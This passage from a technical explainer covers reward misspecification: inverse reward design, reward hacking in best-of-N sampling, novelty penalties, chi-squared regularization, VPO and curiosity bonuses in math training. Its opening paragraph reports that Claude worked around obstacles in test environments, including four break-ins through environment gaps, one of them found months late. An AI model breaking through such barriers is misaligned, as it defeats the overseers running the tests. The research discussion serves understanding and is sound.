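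Anthropic doesn't trace these actions to a novelty bonus. In most cases Claude met an obstacle and worked around it instead of stopping. But a bonus would give an agent one more reason to try whatever a gap in the test environment exposes, and the people running the test may not know about the gap. Anthropic's first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four break-ins, which happened in January 2026. The company didn't find the transcripts containing it until August.

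## Unreliable rewards and language models

The agents described so far could mostly trust their rewards. If an untried option gave a reward of 0.9, it was worth 0.9, and the agent could learn this from one trial. But someone has to write the reward function or train a network to estimate the reward, and they do so with particular cases in mind. In a case they didn't think of, the reward may be wrong. Trying that case doesn't correct the mistake, because the agent only gets another reward from the same faulty source.

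### A reward written without lava

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) is an early statement of this problem. In its example, an engineer builds a robot that should reach a target quickly, preferably over dirt rather than grass. She trains it on land that has only dirt and grass, and her reward works well there. When the robot later meets lava, it takes the shortest route, straight across, because nothing in the reward penalizes lava.

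Their remedy is to treat the written reward as evidence of what Alice wants, not as the definition of it. The robot assumes that she tends to write rewards that work where she tried them out:

probability of the written reward, given the true one, is proportional to exp(β × true value of the behavior it produces in training)

The constant β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer from the reward she wrote which rewards she may have meant. It learns a lot about how she values grass, because a different value for grass would have changed its training routes. The training land had no lava, so every value for lava would have produced the same behavior, and the robot stays as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

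Suppose the target is worth 10, each step costs 1, and the robot assigns equal probability to a lava cell being worth −10, 0 or 10.

| Route | Steps | Lava cells | Worst case | Average | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the lava | 5 | 2 | −15 | 5 | 25 |
| Around it | 8 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A robot that is uncertain about the reward still crosses the lava if it maximizes the average, so the uncertainty has to count against the route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' planner samples possible rewards and picks the route with the best worst case, which has much the same effect as a negative w in the signed rule. The planner worked better when it took the worst case separately at each step than when it took one worst case for the whole route. A small sample may contain no single reward that is bad for every kind of unfamiliar ground.

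A worst-case planner also needs a reference point. Adding the same constant to every possible reward doesn't change the plan, but if each possible reward has a different arbitrary zero, the worst case partly depends on those zeros. The researchers tried several reference points, and the mix of terrain the robot would have covered in training worked best.

In the simulations, the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. The cautious robot avoided lava far more reliably than one that took the reward literally. A second test used two sensors that agreed throughout training. On the test maps, some cells looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other, and the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors identified. In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw numbers for each cell. The cautious robot still mostly avoided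 lava when Alice's reward used those numbers directly. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target. The classifier was likely to label some lava as the target, which misled the literal robot. The cautious robot had to infer the possible rewards from routes planned on the sorted map, so it had more trouble telling where the reward was uncertain.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of their planner. The robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava, because both are unfamiliar. In the table, it gives up a possible 25 for a guaranteed 2.

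### Why more candidates can give a worse answer

Language models run into the same problem when a reward model grades their answers. In best-of-N sampling, a simple way to use a reward model, the language model writes N answers to a question, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. Writing more answers should raise the chance that at least one is good.

Sampling more answers also raises the chance that one of them is bad in a way the reward model overrates. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are good, 0.5% are wrong but score higher than any good answer, and the rest are wrong and score low.

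| Candidates N | Chance that the chosen answer is good |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 4 | 58% |
| 16 | 90% |
| 64 | 73% |
| 512 | 8% |

This is another instance of the optimizer's curse, in a form researchers call reward hacking. The reward model in the example scores 99.5% of answers correctly, but best-of-N selection favors the other 0.5%.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how the loss depends on N. Let ε be the reward model's typical error (the root mean square) on the answers that the language model normally gives. Let C measure coverage, by comparing how often an ideal policy would give each answer with how often the language model does. C is small if the language model already gives good answers fairly often. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, and with rewards between 0 and 1:

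regret ≤ C/N + ε√N

The first term shrinks as N grows, because the candidates are more likely to include a good one. The second term grows because the reward model's average error can be small even when its error on a rare answer is large. If ε is 0.01, the average squared error is 0.0001. An answer that turns up once in 10,000 samples can be overrated by one point without pushing the average above that, and with 10,000 candidates, that answer will probably be among them and get the highest score.

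With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the limit on regret is 0.20 for 100 candidates, 0.33 for 1,000 and 1.00 for 10,000, at which point it guarantees nothing. Huang and colleagues proved that on some problems the actual regret grows this way. The best number of candidates depends on the question, and whoever runs the system usually doesn't know that number.

### Caution, or curiosity with the sign reversed

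Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, keep best-of-N but penalize answers that are unfamiliar to the reward model. They adapt random network distillation (RND), which measures novelty by how poorly a predictor reproduces the output of a fixed target network.

Their target isn't random. It consists of the first ten layers of the reward model, which turn a question and an answer into a long list of numbers that the later layers use to compute the score. The predictor is a simpler network that learns to reproduce this list. It trains on answers that the language model itself wrote to practice questions, so nobody has to label which are right. After that it stays fixed. Each candidate then gets the score:

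score = reward model's score − λ × squared prediction error

This is the signed rule with w = −λ. Checking an answer takes about as much compute as scoring it, and the two can run at the same time.

The researchers used a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, and trained the predictor only on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They then tested up to 512 candidates per problem on GSM8K and on two harder sets, MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard. BigBench-Hard isn't about mathematics. These are the accuracies with 512 candidates:

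| Problems | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K, accuracy with the reward model alone reached 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% with more candidates. With the penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and fell to 81.1%, so the penalty removed most of the decline.

On the other two sets, using the penalty alone and ignoring the reward model worked best, even though the predictor had never seen such problems either. The penalty alone picks the most typical-looking answer, which is tolerable when nothing better is available, while the reward model favored bad answers. On BigBench-Hard, the reward model's accuracy fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7% as it got more candidates to choose from. In the signed rule, using the penalty alone amounts to making w so negative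 that the estimate no longer matters, which is reasonable if relying on the estimate leads to worse choices than ignoring it.

The size of the penalty also mattered on GSM8K. In a separate comparison, the researchers put both scores on the same scale and varied the share of the penalty in the mix:

| Share of the penalty | Reward model's features as target | Random target (ordinary RND) |
|---|---|---|
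| 0% | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| 40% | 76.0% | 72.1% |
| 80% | 81.0% | 74.9% |
| 100% | 79.8% | 72.9% |

A mix with 80% penalty corresponds to w = −4, a strong penalty. Ordinary RND helped a little at N = 512, but its best accuracy at any N was no higher than the best accuracy of the reward model alone. Yu and colleagues conclude that the target has to represent something relevant to the task. A random network can detect that an answer is unusual in some way, but most ways of being unusual are unrelated to whether the reward model will misjudge the answer.

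Predictors with the full architecture of the target reproduced its features about twice as accurately as simpler ones, but led to slightly lower accuracy on the problems. This is probably because they also reproduced the features of unfamiliar answers, which made those answers harder to detect. Nikulin and colleagues had seen this with predictors too large for their targets.

One problem in the paper shows what the penalty does. Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The task is to find how much more Raymond does than David. In one long, numbered answer, the language model halved David's load instead of Sarah's and arrived at 50 pounds instead of 100. The reward model ranked this answer first out of 1,000, but with the penalty it dropped to 996th. On another problem, the penalty raised a short correct answer from 976th to first.

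The result is harder to interpret because the wrong answer also ignored an instruction to put the final number after a special marker. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that on easy problems most answers contain the right number, and that the penalty helps partly by filtering out answers in the wrong format. Their figures don't separate this effect from the benefit of avoiding wrong reasoning. A format check would have been a much simpler way to filter out badly formatted answers.

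### Penalizing the whole distribution

Huang and colleagues had taken a different route. They don't estimate how unfamiliar each answer is. Their penalty applies to the whole distribution of answers and depends on how far it moves from what the language model would normally produce. They look for the distribution that maximizes:

average score − β × χ² distance from the language model

The χ² (chi-squared) distance grows with the square of the change in an answer's probability relative to its original probability, so it becomes very large if a rare answer turns into a common one. The solution has a simple form:

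new share of an answer = old share × max(0, score − λ)/β

Here λ is a cutoff, chosen so that the shares add up to 1. Take a question with three possible answers, one of which is rare and overrated:

| Answer | Old share | Score | New share, β = 0.5 | New share, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 70% | 0.2 | 44.8% | 0% |
| Good | 29.9% | 0.8 | 55.0% | 99.5% |
| Rare and overrated | 0.1% | 1.0 | 0.2% | 0.5% |

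Best-of-N with 5,000 candidates would return the overrated answer 99% of the time. Under the χ² penalty, an answer's share can grow only by a factor of about 1/β, however high it scores. The algorithm draws candidates to estimate the cutoff, then draws more and accepts each with a probability that depends on its score.

With a suitable β, the regret is at most of order ε√C, which is the best that any algorithm can guarantee from this information. In the earlier example, that is about 0.03, compared with 0.10 for best-of-N with an ideal N (again ignoring constants and logarithms). Adding more candidates doesn't weaken this guarantee. In tests on GSM8K, best-of-N got worse beyond a certain N, while this method didn't. But the ideal β depends on ε and C, which are usually unknown.

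Yu and colleagues, including Block, a coauthor of the earlier paper, consider the distribution-level penalty too conservative because it treats answers with the same score and rarity alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge them. They note that the penalty kept accuracy from falling but often struggled to beat best-of-N with a well-chosen N. In their comparison on GSM8K, caution held up better, and combining the two penalties was about as stable as caution alone.

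The χ² penalty has stronger mathematical support than caution. Huang and colleagues assume only that the reward model is fairly accurate on the language model's usual answers. The proof for caution uses a simplified setting in which answers are points in space. The reward model is exactly right in some directions, and all its errors lie in the others, which don't affect the true reward. The proof therefore assumes that an unfamiliar feature can mislead the reward model but never improve an answer.

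### One term with two signs

Best-of-N sampling does not change the language model. When the designer also uses the reward to train the model, they may be able to collect new judgments during training, which would be a reason to add a novelty bonus.

Value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO), the method with a variable called "sign", covers both situations. If r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of two answers, the chance that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)), so equal rewards give 50% and a lead of 1 gives 73%. The usual method picks the reward function that best explains the recorded choices. Mei and colleagues instead pick the one that minimizes:

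misfit to the choices − sign × α × J

J is the highest value the language model could reach if this reward function were true, after a penalty for moving away from its starting version. The constant α sets the term's strength. A sign of +1 favors reward functions with a high J, and a sign of −1 favors those with a low J.

Without a further constraint, adding 100 to the reward of every answer would raise J by 100 while leaving all the comparisons unchanged. Mei and colleagues prevent this by choosing a set of reference answers, such as those from the starting model, and requiring their average reward to be zero.

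The same requirement turns J into something easy to compute. For any reward function r, the best language model has a known form: it multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales, where β is the charge for moving away. Turning this around gives:

r = β × log(new probability/starting probability) + J

Now average both sides over the reference answers. The left side is zero, so:

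J = −β × average of log(new probability/starting probability)

If training halves the probability of every reference answer and β is 0.1, J is 0.069. The optimistic version therefore lowers the probability of the reference answers, moving the model toward other answers, while the pessimistic version keeps that probability high. The method needs no separate reward model. It adds one term to direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard way to train a language model directly from comparisons.

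For rewards with a linear structure, Mei and colleagues proved that online regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds. They also proved that offline loss shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons, provided the data cover good answers. These are the usual rates for optimism and pessimism, but the constants are much worse. The online bound contains the factor exp(2B + B/β), where B limits the size of the reward's weights. This factor is about 160,000 for B = 1 and β = 0.1.

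They tested the pessimistic version on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, by pairing each correct answer with each wrong one. DPO's accuracy dropped markedly after 1,000 training steps and kept falling, while VPO's held steady. VPO also did better than DPO and another standard method on all three language models they tried.

The results for the optimistic version are weaker. In one experiment, a model learned to summarize posts while another language model judged pairs of its summaries. VPO improved less steadily than online DPO but finished ahead, by a wider margin with the larger of two exploration weights. In another experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model went through three rounds of training with fresh judgments. The first two result columns show how often a judge preferred its answers to a standard model's, corrected for length. The last two show its score out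 of 10 on a conversation test.

| Round | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, VPO | Conversation, DPO | Conversation, VPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.5% | 22.5% | 7.53 | 7.50 |
| 2 | 22.1% | 21.8% | 7.55 | 7.62 |
| 3 | 22.2% | 22.2% | 7.46 | 7.61 |

VPO had the higher win rate only after the first round, and by the third the two methods were level. The bonus may have helped VPO find good answers sooner, but by this measure the answers ended up no better. On conversation, VPO had a small lead in the last two rounds.

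### A bonus where answers can be checked

Mathematics problems with known answers don't require a reward model. A program compares the language model's final answer with the correct one, and this comparison is as reliable for strange solutions as for familiar ones.

Training on such problems tends to narrow a model's behavior too early, so *CDE* (curiosity-driven exploration; Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) adds a curiosity bonus. The researchers first tried counting similar solutions, but settled on two other signals because most solutions fell into the same few cells of the count, which hardly distinguished between them.

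One novelty signal is how unlikely the solution was according to the model that wrote it, measured as the average of −log(probability) over its tokens (word pieces). This average is 0.11 if every token had a probability of 0.9 and 0.69 if every token had a probability of 0.5. The other signal comes from the network that estimates, partway through a solution, how much reward is still to come. Dai and colleagues give this network several output heads, train each on a different sample of the data, and use the spread of their estimates as the bonus. The spread shrank during training and was larger on problems from outside the training set, as expected of a novelty measure.

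A bonus for surprise alone would encourage nonsense, because a string of random words is extremely surprising. The method therefore caps the bonus:

total reward = r + ω × min(|r|/κ, α × surprise)

Here r is the reward for the answer, ω sets the weight of the bonus at the current stage of training, α scales the surprise and κ sets the cap. As long as ω is smaller than κ, the bonus can't turn a penalty into a reward. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, with κ = 2 and both ω and α at 1:

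| Answer | Tokens with probability 0.9 | Tokens with probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.11 | 1.50 |
| Wrong | −0.89 | −0.50 |

Any correct answer still scores higher than any wrong one. The model learns most from correct answers it found unlikely and receives the harshest penalty for wrong answers it was confident in. A bonus for general randomness wouldn't do this, because it depends on all the words the model might have written next, not on the one it chose.

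Dai and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with two standard algorithms, GRPO and PPO, and tested it on four sets of competition problems, including some from AIME, a demanding high-school math competition.

| Training | Average of four tests | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48.2% | 20.8% | 21.0% |
| GRPO with surprise bonus | 50.6% | 23.3% | 23.5% |
| PPO | 46.5% | 17.8% | 17.5% |
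| PPO with 16 heads | 48.6% | 20.5% | 20.0% |

The gains are consistent but modest. An AIME year has 30 problems, so a gain of 2.5 percentage points is less than one extra problem per attempt. The bonus helped more when the model had 16 attempts at each problem and needed only one success. With GRPO, it raised the share of AIME 2024 problems solved this way from 41.9% to 48.5%, which suggests that the model kept a wider range of approaches.

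The bonus raised the average only when it was reduced over time. With a constant ω, the average was 48.2%, the same as without a bonus. Gradual reductions gave 48.7% or 49.7%, depending on their shape, and keeping the bonus high early and then cutting it abruptly gave 50.6%. A reliable checker makes it safe to try unusual solutions, but the model still has to eventually stop exploring and settle on what works.

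### Rewarding confidence instead

Other training methods proposed since 2025 do the opposite and reward a language model for being confident in its own answers. They are attractive because they need no answer key. In the signed rule, they give unfamiliar answers a negative w. In the purest version, confidence is the only reward, so the penalty has no outside estimate to correct.

Whether rewarding a model for confidence can work depends on what the model already tends to get right. Suppose it answers some questions correctly 60% of the time and others 40% of the time, and its wrong answers to a given question are always the same. The reward pushes it toward its more frequent answer to each question, so its accuracy rises to 100% on the first kind of question and falls to 0% on the second.

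| Share of questions with 60% accuracy | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 55% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 45% | 25% |

The reward makes the model more consistent without giving it new information. With an answer key, the model could learn to get both kinds right, and the correct answers to which it had assigned low probability would be the most useful.

Dai and colleagues found that early in ordinary GRPO training, the model was more confident in its correct solutions than in its wrong ones. This gap shrank and then disappeared as training went on, which they call calibration collapse. With the surprise bonus, the gap lasted throughout training. Without the bonus, a reward for confidence would therefore have favored correct solutions at first, but much less later. They suggest that better calibration also helps methods such as self-certainty and DeepConf, which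 use a model's confidence to select among finished answers. A bonus for surprise in training can thus make it safer to prefer confident answers afterward.

Similarly, picking the most familiar answer was the best of the three options in Caution's results on MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, although familiarity to a reward model's features isn't the same as a language model's confidence. Selecting by either one is a fallback for someone who has no reliable judge and whose model is right more often when its output is typical. Neither can lead to a correct answer that the model hardly ever gives.

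### How good the judge has to be

A novelty bonus makes sense for an output that a trustworthy judge will assess before anyone relies on it. In the best-of-N example with 512 candidates, replacing the reward model with a perfect checker would raise the chance of a good answer from 8% to almost 100%, even though the language model would produce the same strange answers.

Judges are rarely perfect, and they need to be more accurate on new kinds of answers than on familiar ones. Suppose only 5% of the answers of some new kind are good, and the judge approves 95% of the good ones. If it also approves 0.1% of the bad ones, 98% of the approved answers are good. If it approves 20% of the bad ones, only 20% of the approved answers are good. Approving 20% of bad answers may be adequate when most answers are good, but not when the model is searching for rare successes.

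New data is therefore not enough by itself. In VPO's online experiments, the new judgments came from other language models, which may share the blind spots of the model they judge. Sahoo and colleagues' most conservative model also constantly received new rewards, but from a learned reward model with exploitable flaws. Even an answer key covers only the final answer, and Dai and colleagues suspect that training on final answers neglects the reasoning that leads to them, so a model may be rewarded for a lucky guess.

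If no reliable judgment is on its way, the agent may be able to ask for one. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, adds this to the robot that might meet lava. The robot collects a batch of places it has encountered, then shows a person several possible reward functions and asks which of them leads to the best behavior in each place. It picks the set of functions whose comparison it expects to be most informative. Meanwhile it plans with a penalty, either by assuming the worst plausible reward for each cell or by using:

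score = average reward − coefficient × variance of the reward

Suppose the robot again thinks that unfamiliar ground is worth −10, 0 or 10. The variance is 67, so with a coefficient of 0.1 the ground scores −6.7 and the robot stays away. If the person's answers rule out −10 and leave 0 and 10 equally likely, the average rises to 5, the variance falls to 25 and the score becomes 2.5. The robot can now go there without any change to the coefficient. If the answers had ruled out 10 instead, the score would have been −7.5, and the robot would have avoided the lava mainly because its average value was −5, rather than because it was unfamiliar.
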